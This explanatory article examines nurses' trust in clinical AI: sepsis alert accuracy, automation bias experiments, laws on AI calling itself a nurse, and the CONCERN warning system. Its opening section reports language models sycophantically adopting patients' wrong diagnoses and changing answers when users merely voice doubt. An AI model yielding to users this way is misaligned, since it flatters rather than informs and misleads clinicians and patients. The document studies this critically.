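Diagnosis gives a model more room to drift toward a patient's view. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted, over three turns, on a particular wrong diagnosis without adding new symptoms. On average, the models made the patient's belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was a near miss. Two current consumer models had lower rates on near misses, 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, accepted an invented disease half the time, while Claude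 Sonnet 5 never did.

GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the near-miss conversations, usually to something the patient had not proposed. Across the models, a patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease caused more changes than most patients who argued for a particular disease. A nurse who writes "are you sure?" may therefore get a different answer even though nothing about the patient has changed, and she could easily take the new answer for a correction.

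The more often a model agrees with a nurse's mistakes, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that she is right. Suppose a nurse's suspicion is right in 60 of 100 cases and the model agrees every time she is right. If it also agrees with 32% of her 40 wrong suspicions, about 13, its agreement is correct in 60 of 73 cases, or 82%. If it agrees with only 4 of the 40, its agreement is correct 94% of the time. The nurse can't tell from the agreement itself which of the two models she is using. One of the German trainees described "a false sense of security" when the AI's idea matched the trainee's own.

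The error can also be accidental. *When helpfulness backfires*, a study of how models respond to illogical medical requests, warns that even simple mistakes in what a user types could lead a model to give false information. A tired nurse who enters the wrong drug name might get a fluent answer based on that mistake.

### Summaries that look complete

An AI summary of a patient's chart can mislead by leaving something out. A nurse may notice a wrong dose, but nothing in a well-written paragraph shows that an allergy is missing. To find the omission, she has to read the record, which the summary was supposed to spare her. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that nurses would be least likely to check a summary when the chart is long, which is also when a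 summary is most useful.

The evidence on what clinicians do is mixed. In *AI‐powered nursing handoffs*, about 107 nurses rated their trust in AI and their comfort with AI-generated patient reports, and the median was 2 out of 5 for both. Nurses with so little trust might well check a summary, at least at first. But low survey ratings don't show that nurses check summaries against the record when the next shift is waiting.

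*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that gathers information from patients before they see a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not. This gives some reassurance that doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, since copying would probably have left a trace in the notes. However, the notes can't show whether doctors verified the reports or ignored them, and a doctor about to question the patient in person can check a report more easily than a nurse who takes over eight charts.

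### Sofiya and the "AI nurse"

Some AI systems also have a nurse's name, voice or uniform. These features can lead people to extend the trust they place in the job title to software, even though it holds no licence that could be revoked.

Mount Sinai uses an agent called Sofiya to telephone heart patients. Its designers gave it a "soft-spoken, calming" voice, and life-size promotional cutouts show it as a woman in scrubs, Scientific American reports. Sofiya reportedly saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or roughly nine hours a week. The nurse Denash Forbes testified that nurses still needed to check Sofiya's work, and it is unclear whether the figure subtracts that time. A pleasant call may leave a patient sure that she has understood her instructions even if she hasn't, so the nurse who admits her has to check.

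Calling an AI a "nurse" may not be enough to persuade many people. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults written health advice and told them it came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale of credibility, the human nurse's advice averaged 3.53, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21, and the last two did not differ significantly. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was small (0.18).

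This experiment used a text label, without a voice or picture. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the source of the advice. This is a normal attention check, but it would also have excluded people who mistook the AI nurse for a human, a mistake that several US states have passed laws to prevent.

### Laws on the title of nurse

Laws now in force in Oregon, Washington and California restrict how AI may present itself. Oregon's began with nurses' alarm at a company's $9-an-hour AI program for nursing work, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2025). Travis Nelson, a nurse and state representative, proposed banning any "nonhuman" entity from using the title "nurse". Legislators then removed that general title from the bill. The final version, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025), covers eight specific titles, including registered nurse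 and certified nursing assistant. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2748* (2025). A company could apparently still offer an "AI nurse" in Oregon without breaking this act.

In Washington, an AI system may not call itself a nurse. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026), in force since 11 June 2026, reserves the word "nurse" for licensed people and forbids nonhuman entities to use other "words, letters, signs, or figures" to indicate that they are registered nurses. A picture of a woman in scrubs might count as a sign, but the act doesn't mention uniforms or voices. The state nurses' association promoted the bill, according to WSNA's *Sorry AI, you can’t call yourself a nurse* (2026), and nobody testified against it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* (2026).

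The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which covers all licensed health professions, prohibits terms, letters or phrases in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology confirms that the rules have applied since 1 January 2026. Tennessee and Idaho passed narrower laws in 2026 against chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

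Sofiya works in New York, which is not one of these states. The laws also mainly protect patients. A nurse usually knows that the summary on her screen came from software, and banning a title doesn't change the software's confident tone or its tendency to agree with her.

### What manner would serve a nurse?

Making AI systems blunt or awkward would also have drawbacks. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and health care laboratory at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that an AI tool should behave like a well-trained team member: "If this new member is unintelligible, people aren't gonna use it." A patient who is embarrassed to keep asking a busy nurse may also ask a courteous telephone agent more questions.

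Ignoring good advice can harm clinicians' decisions as much as following bad advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists whose own answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time. When their own answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. The participants already tended to keep their own answers, so more hedging by the AI would hardly have helped them.

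A warning that appears on every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", can't help a nurse tell a doubtful answer from a sound one, and she will probably stop reading it. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion.

A more useful message would name the data the system is missing. "No urine output recorded since 04:00" gives a nurse something to check and appears only when true. A language model should also keep its answer when a user merely disagrees. If it changes its answer, it should state the new fact that justifies the change. These suggestions follow from the experiments on sycophancy and stated uncertainty but still need testing with nurses, especially for alerts. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) warn in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that findings about AI in one role, such as an assistant, may not apply to another,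 such as an alert system.

Such a message might have mattered with the sepsis alert Adam Hart disputed. If the software had not taken the woman's kidney failure into account, a line on the screen saying so would have given the charge nurse a reason to pause before ordering the fluids, and Hart would not have had to argue alone against the alert.

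## When is trust too high or too low?

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is for the case at hand. Overtrust exceeds that level and undertrust falls short of it. Asking a nurse how much she trusts the software can't show whether her trust is calibrated, because that also depends on how reliable the software is. A rating of 2 out of 5 may be far too low if the software is reliable, or still too high if it isn't.

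### Measuring reliance

Trust is hard to observe, so researchers often measure what people do with an AI's advice. They need to measure both how often a nurse follows wrong advice and how often she rejects right advice, because a nurse who accepts every recommendation never rejects right advice but follows all the wrong advice.

Hospitals often have only the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that staff dismiss or change. This rate doesn't show whether the overridden recommendations were wrong. Suppose a system makes 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations, and two nurses each override ten, a rate of 10%. The first nurse overrides only wrong recommendations, so she still follows half of the wrong advice. The second overrides only right ones, so she follows all the wrong advice and rejects an eighth of the right advice. Interpreting the low dismissal rate for the COMPOSER sepsis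 alert would require knowing which alerts the nurses dismissed and what happened to those patients.

It is hard to tell on a real ward whether trust is too high or too low, because successful early treatment can look just like a false alarm. Experiments with planted errors, like the ChatGPT trials with physicians, avoid this problem, but they usually use written cases.

Sivaraman and colleagues also object to treating reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting. Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, and a wrong diagnosis can still prompt a useful test. Following a false alert takes a few minutes if the nurse only has to check the patient, but it could do serious harm if the protocol adds a large dose of fluid. A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses rely on alerts too much should therefore record what they did for the patient as well as which button they pressed.

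### What one alert is worth

Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. If 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, a system that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

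Only 16 of the 114 alerts (14%) are true. False alerts outnumber true ones because so few patients deteriorate. The 10% false-alert rate applies to 980 patients, while the 80% detection rate applies to only 20.

A nurse can therefore reasonably doubt any single alert, since six in seven are false. But ignoring all of them would be a mistake, because a patient with an alert is seven times as likely to deteriorate as the average patient, and about 31 times as likely as a patient without one. If a bedside check takes five minutes, checking all 114 patients with alerts takes nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each deteriorating patient found. That seems a good use of time unless the checks keep nurses from patients who need them more.

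A nurse with well-calibrated trust checks the patient after such an alert but expects to find nothing wrong. This is hard to keep up for months, and the weaker response that sets in after many false alarms is called alert fatigue.

The absence of an alert can mislead nurses in a different way. Only four of the 886 patients without an alert deteriorate, so a nurse who assumes that these patients will not deteriorate is correct 99.5% of the time. But a nurse without the software who assumed that no patient would deteriorate would be correct 98% of the time. The four patients the system misses are one in five of those who deteriorate.

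Now suppose a nurse is worried about 100 patients and puts each one's risk of deteriorating at 30%. If her estimate is right, 30 will deteriorate, and the system will miss six of them. It will also give no alert for 63 of the 70 who don't deteriorate. Six of the 69 patients without an alert will therefore deteriorate, or about 9%. The lack of an alert should reassure her somewhat, but these patients still have nearly 20 times the risk of a typical patient without an alert.

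This assumes that the system's misses are unrelated to what worried her. If she is reacting to something that isn't in the record, such as the look of a patient's skin, the system is probably more likely than usual to miss the problem, and the lack of an alert should reassure her less. She may still find it hard to get help. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) lists difficulty justifying a concern when a prediction model has not reached its alert threshold as one of the barriers nurses face.

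The right level of trust also depends on the ward. If 10% of patients deteriorate instead of 2%, the same system's alerts are correct 47% of the time. A nurse who moves between two such wards should trust an alert more on the ward where more patients deteriorate.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of a disputed alert is the sepsis model that Epic sells with its health records software. Studies of it usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

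In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The researchers and Epic had defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

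Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, so the 2021 result no longer applies to hospitals that have switched. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A Northwell Health review of outside evaluations, described by TechTarget, gives the sepsis model an average AUC of 0.65, but its search ended in August 2025, before three large studies of the second version came out.

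Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, and the second version did better at every site. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, without adapting it to local patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group. All the figures below use the broad Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

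| Study | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11.4% |

The second version is better, but most of the patients it flags still don't have sepsis. The Tufts hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied had six false alerts for every true one, which is close to the worked example.

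Even these percentages may overstate how well the model performs, because they count each patient once, while the software produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues checked scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. This is probably closer to what nurses experience, since they have to respond to each alert without knowing how the stay will end.

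Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals reduce the number of alerts by muting them for some hours after the first one. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance, apparently because an early false alert suppressed later ones that would have been true. Muting might reduce alert fatigue, but a nurse who sees no alert may not know whether the patient's score is low or the alert is muted.

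The model's accuracy also varies within one hospital. For predicting sepsis in the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so an intensive care nurse has reason to trust the score less than an emergency nurse does. Accuracy depended on the definition of sepsis too. Over the whole stay, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

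The software's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases for this reason, depending on the site. A nurse should draw no conclusion from the absence of an alert during that hour.

None of the three studies measured whether the alerts helped patients. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its sepsis model.

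### Over-trusting, balanced and resistant nurses

There is little evidence on whether nurses trust AI alerts as much as the alerts' accuracy warrants. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 registered nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, from January to March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists by urgency and suggested text for notes. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training in any of these tools.

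The paper reports that 26.8% of the nurses over-trusted AI, 41.0% had balanced trust and 32.2% resisted it. The researchers formed these groups using a statistical method that finds clusters of similar people. They based the clusters on six scores for each nurse, not on answers about trust: alert fatigue, moral distress (the strain of knowing what is right but being unable to do it), mental workload, sleep problems, resilience and the psychological safety of the team. The method found three groups, under heavy, moderate and light strain. The researchers then compared the groups on two scales about AI and named them, calling the nurses who reported little strain "over-trusting".

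One of the two scales measured how strongly nurses intended to override AI. Nurses read about eight situations, including one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and reported how likely they would be to dismiss or change the recommendation. Dismissing that alert could be right or wrong, depending on the patient. The scale therefore shows which nurses are more willing to override AI, but not whether they would be wrong to do so.

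The group under light strain was labelled over-trusting, but it scored highest on the other scale, about when to accept or question AI output. Elsewhere the paper treats a high score on that scale as a sign of balanced trust, which would make this group's trust the most balanced of all. The label "resistant" is also relative. The average override intention was 14.3 on a scale from 8 to 40, so the typical nurse thought she would probably not override the AI.

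The findings about working conditions are more useful than the labels. Alert fatigue had the strongest association with override intention (a standardised coefficient of 0.32), followed by moral distress (0.24). Nurses in teams with more psychological safety intended to override somewhat less (−0.17). All the factors together explained 34% of the variation. Override intention averaged 9.4 in the third of nurses with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 in the third with the most. (Averages that far apart would normally go with a correlation of about 0.5 or more, but the paper reports 0.38, so these figures need some caution.)

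Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and override intention, and this part was weaker in teams with more psychological safety. Perhaps nurses worn down by alerts come to feel that the software is pushing them to act against their judgement, and resist it unless they can raise the problem with colleagues. But this was another one-time survey, so that explanation is untested.

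The wording of the questions may also account for some of the association. One item on the alert-fatigue scale is "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them," which is close to the behaviour the researchers were trying to explain. They had no records of how nurses responded to real alerts. With so little training, some nurses may have been expressing a general opinion of AI. Hospitals may have good reason to cut unnecessary alerts, whatever the effect on trust. In the most fatigued third, 42.3% of nurses said they were likely to leave within a year, compared with 13.4% in the least fatigued third.

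### The cost of too little trust

Resisting an alert harms patients only if the alert would have helped them. One of the few randomised trials on this point tested CONCERN, an early warning system that uses nurses' records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check and write about that patient more often. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the model uses the timing and frequency of these assessments to calculate an hourly risk score. The whole team sees the score as a green, yellow or red icon. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that other staff rarely look at the concerns nurses write in the record, and CONCERN was meant to put this neglected information to use.

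Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in two US health systems to show the icon or not. Each health system ran the trial for a year, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the icon and 265 in 27,869 stays without it, or roughly one fewer death for every 250 stays with the icon. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. AMIA, a medical informatics association, reports the same reductions for the version later published in Nature Medicine, and hospital stays more than half a day shorter.

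Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. This may be a good sign, because staff who notice trouble sooner might move patients sooner. But it also makes the result on deaths harder to interpret. The analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event, so a patient who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care was counted as a transfer, not a death. More transfers could therefore lower the number of recorded deaths even if just as many patients died. It is unclear how much of the difference in recorded deaths this explains.

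If most of the benefit is real, too little trust in the icon would reduce it. The icon did not interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help, so the icon could help only if staff looked at it and took it seriously. A nurse who ignored every red icon in the belief that computers can't understand patients would also have ignored other nurses' worries, which the icon partly reflected.

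Overtrust could also damage this system. If nurses began to check patients less because the icon was green, they would remove the signal the model uses. This is only a guess, but a hospital could test it by tracking how often nurses assess patients with green icons.

### Should nurses defer to a more accurate system?

Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a nurse working alone is right in 80. One could argue that she should follow the system rather than override it, because it is right more often than she is. Nurses may dislike this argument, but it is a serious one, because a professional duty to check the system does not by itself make their checks accurate.

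Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula for the combined error rate:

$$\text{error} = R(1-A) + (1-R)(1-p)$$

Here *R* is how often the clinician follows the AI, *A* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the clinician's accuracy alone. With the figures above, a nurse who always follows the system is wrong 10% of the time. If she follows it 80% of the time and uses her own judgement in the rest, she is wrong 12% of the time. Even a perfect AI would not remove all errors, because clinicians would not always follow it. In Tajima's model, experienced clinicians on simple tasks would follow a perfect AI only about 57% of the time. If they were 80% accurate alone, they would be wrong in 8.6% of cases.

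Tajima's main results come from a simpler version of the model, in which clinicians are always right when they reject the AI. To keep errors below 10%, the AI had to be 89% accurate for novices on complex tasks and 81% accurate for experienced clinicians on simple ones. These figures are not standards for nursing, because Tajima estimated the effect of accuracy on reliance from three online experiments in which 3,502 members of the public predicted whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. Tajima took the effects of experience and complexity from theory, so novices' greater reliance on AI is an assumption of the model.

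In the speed-dating data, people's reliance on the AI rose by only about 2 percentage points when its accuracy rose by 10. If nurses are similar, they will tend to overtrust poor systems and undertrust good ones.

The formula assumes that a clinician is just as likely to follow the AI when it is wrong as when it is right, a limitation that matters for the argument about deferring. Tajima also tested a version where clinicians catch more of the wrong advice, and the accuracy required of the AI fell sharply. For novices on complex tasks, with a target error rate below 20%, it fell from 78% to as low as 52%.

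When an AI system gives yes-or-no recommendations, a nurse reduces errors only if she rejects more wrong ones than right ones. If 90 out of 100 recommendations are right, and she rejects six of the ten wrong ones and four of the right ones, errors fall from ten to eight. If she instead rejects ten of the right ones, errors rise to 14. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, she has to reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right advice. For a system that is right 99 times in 100, the rate has to be more than 99 times as high.

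A nurse who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve on it, but only if she has information the system lacks and can tell when that information matters. Comparing their average accuracy therefore doesn't show whether she can do so.

Nurses often have information that the software lacks. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, report that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. It is harder to know when such knowledge should outweigh the software's score. A nurse may know many things about a patient that are not in the record, most of which have no bearing on sepsis. Tajima cites research in which people working with AI did not always outperform either people or AI alone, and sometimes did worse.

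The argument for deferring is also limited to prediction. A nurse can accept that a score predicts sepsis better than she does and still refuse to give an unsafe treatment, as Adam Hart did. The arithmetic above weights all errors equally, but an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than a missed deterioration.

The evidence a nurse needs should therefore depend on what she is deciding. A vague worry is enough reason to recheck a patient the system has not flagged, since checking takes little time and nurses' worries are informative. But if the system has a better record than she does, she should usually be able to name something it did not take into account before rejecting its recommendation. That standard will help patients only if nurses can recognise wrong advice, often in the middle of a busy shift.

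## What happens to nurses' judgement when the AI is wrong?

In one of the largest experiments on whether nurses can recognise wrong advice, participants judged patients better than usual when an AI system's prediction was right, and much worse than usual when it was badly wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published the experiment in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025.

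### The Ohio State experiment

*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses reviewed patient cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. All ten cases came from real intensive care records. For each one, a screen showed the patient's background details, vital signs and laboratory results.

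The researchers compared four conditions. In one, participants saw only this display. In another, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, shown as a percentage with a solid red bar. In a third, the AI marked the data most relevant to the patient's condition. In the last, they saw both the estimate and the marked data.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports a study in which participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale that ran up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct AI predictions than with no AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

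A loss of more than 100% sounds impossible, but the researchers measured the change relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. These invented ratings show how that can happen:

| | Average concern, emergencies | Average concern, non-emergencies | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | |
| Correct predictions | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 60% better |
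| Misleading predictions | 4.9 | 5.1 | −0.2 | 110% worse |

At a loss of 100%, participants would rate both groups of patients the same. Above 100%, they worry more about the patients who are safe than about those in danger. A nurse who used such ratings to decide whom to see first would do slightly worse than one who picked at random.

The AI performed poorly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, so in principle each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. But when the AI gave a misleading prediction for one of these cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

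Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and the annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar "swept everything else away." Performance fell even when the annotated data did not support the prediction.

The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to the AI changing how participants thought about the patients, not to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

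The ratings could also have a more modest explanation. Suppose each participant gave three quarters of the weight to her own view and one quarter to the AI's percentage. If the AI put the risk at 84% for emergencies and 16% for the other patients, or the other way round when it was wrong, the result would be exactly the ratings in the table. For an emergency with a misleading prediction, for example, 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 4.9. So a large loss doesn't require anyone to hand over the decision, and a nurse could truthfully say that she had relied mainly on her own judgement. (If participants on their own separated the two groups more clearly than in this example, the AI must have had more weight.)

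The results don't mean that nurses would be better off without AI. If correct predictions helped and wrong ones harmed as much as in the table, gains and losses would cancel out when the AI was right about 65% of the time, and a more accurate system would improve nurses' average performance. The researchers object to relying on such averages because many small gains can hide a rare disaster. One missed emergency may well matter more to a ward than a dozen slightly more accurate ratings.

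Most participants in the experiment were students still learning to judge patients, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few for a reliable separate estimate. With only ten cases, participants had little time to learn where the AI tended to go wrong. They also couldn't check on the patient in person, and their answers didn't affect anyone's care. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but students may still be easier to mislead. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

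The screen-only task is realistic for some nurses, such as the one at UCHealth who watches flagged patients from a remote centre, but less so for a bedside nurse.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the AI missed

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a false sepsis alert leads a nurse to start fluids that a patient doesn't need. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. AI Frontiers gives an invented example from an understaffed surgical ward at night. A patient's heart rate has been rising slowly for hours, but the algorithm misses it and a dashboard marks the patient as "low risk". The nurse moves on to others, and minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges.

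The harm from an AI system that fails to give a warning is hard to study, because an experiment that asks participants to rate every patient also makes them look at every patient. The Ohio State participants had to consider all ten cases, whereas a nurse on a night shift might never open the chart of a patient the system hadn't flagged. Experiments of this kind may therefore underestimate the harm.

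The clearest evidence on omissions comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see. Still, the readers looked at every image, and with the AI they missed cancers they could otherwise have found.

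*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. This matters for early warning systems, which give no alert for most patients.

### Experiments with nurses on wounds, language models and triage

Wound care offers a simple test because experts can agree on the right answer from a photograph. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany whether the edges of chronic wounds were macerated (softened by too much moisture). Participants judged six images alone and then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. They knew about the recommendations but not that some would be wrong. Although the study deliberately excluded time pressure and competing work, nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations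 and physicians with 38%.

That 39% is hard to interpret on its own. Participants could answer yes, no or not sure, and the researchers counted "not sure" as half an agreement. Someone who guessed every time would therefore have agreed with about half of the wrong recommendations. A nurse who misread a wound without being influenced by the AI would also count as agreeing with it.

A second analysis, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that the AI changed people's answers. It covers 1,338 decisions about wound maceration by 223 physicians and nurses. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct AI recommendation as with a wrong one. For example, if participants were right half the time with wrong advice, they would be right about 91% of the time with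 correct advice. The overall effect of having AI advice, compared with no AI, was unclear, presumably because gains from correct advice and losses from wrong advice largely offset each other.

In the second analysis, participants' trust in AI made no significant difference to their accuracy, so a hospital could not have used a survey of trust to find the people most at risk. In the first analysis, however, people who saw more benefit in the system agreed with more of its errors. The two papers come from the same research group and may share participants, so they should probably not count as independent confirmation of each other.

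*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested how clinicians responded to advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers recruited 68 people through a paid online panel, of whom 59 said they were registered nurses and nine said they were physicians. Each participant read 21 short, fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points.

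Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections; without those, the figures are 52% and 13%. Before they learned the answer, participants also rated each recommendation on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and willingness to act. After adjustment, wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than right ones. The study can't show whether many participants sensed that something was off and accepted the advice anyway, or whether some saw the error and rejected the advice while others saw nothing, because both would produce the same averages.

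Seeing the AI fail did not make participants much harder to mislead. The AI's first four recommendations were right. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong one. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong ones, although by then they knew that the AI made mistakes. The later cases may have been harder, so these results don't prove that feedback is useless.

Participants did use their own judgement. They made the right decision in 66% of cases, while the AI was right in only 48%. But no group worked without AI for comparison, and diagnosis from a short text is not a normal nursing task. A hospital would also probably not keep a system that is wrong more than half the time.

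The evidence on triage is much thinner. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports studies from Canada and Australia in which AI triage systems agreed with expert nurses in 76% to 92% of cases. The agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the rest, or what a nurse on duty would do when the software's urgency level differs from her own. An experiment with planted errors could answer this. In a pilot at a Jordanian hospital, nurses raised automation bias as a concern.

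These results seem to conflict with the interviews by Sengul and colleagues, in which intensive care nurses said they always checked AI output. One reason may be that the experiments gave participants little to check the output against. A nurse who can touch the patient's skin or ask a question may well catch an error that looks convincing on a screen.

Another reason may be that people are poor judges of how AI affects them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Nurses may be equally mistaken about how often they check the AI's output, and only observation on the ward could settle whether they are.

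### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias. These explanations can all apply at once, but each predicts errors in different situations.

Anchoring means that a number people see early pulls their later estimates towards it. Suppose a nurse sees a 16% risk and assumes the patient is probably fine. If she then notices a fast heart rate, she becomes more worried, but less than if she had noticed it first. This can happen even if she has read every figure on the screen. The Ohio State results fit this explanation, because participants could see all the patient's data and the percentage still influenced them more.

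If anchoring is the cause, people who form a judgement before they see the AI's should be less likely to change it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives some support for this. Pathology experts first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw the AI's advice. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they changed a correct first judgement to match the AI's wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. This is far below the 50% that Choudhury and colleagues found, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, and the pathology experts were working in their own field.

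A nurse may also stop looking for evidence once the AI has given an answer. Normally she might check a patient's urine output, look at his recent medicines and ask how he feels. A low score seems to settle the question, so she skips those steps and misses a fact that would have changed her mind. If this is the cause, errors should become more common as checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

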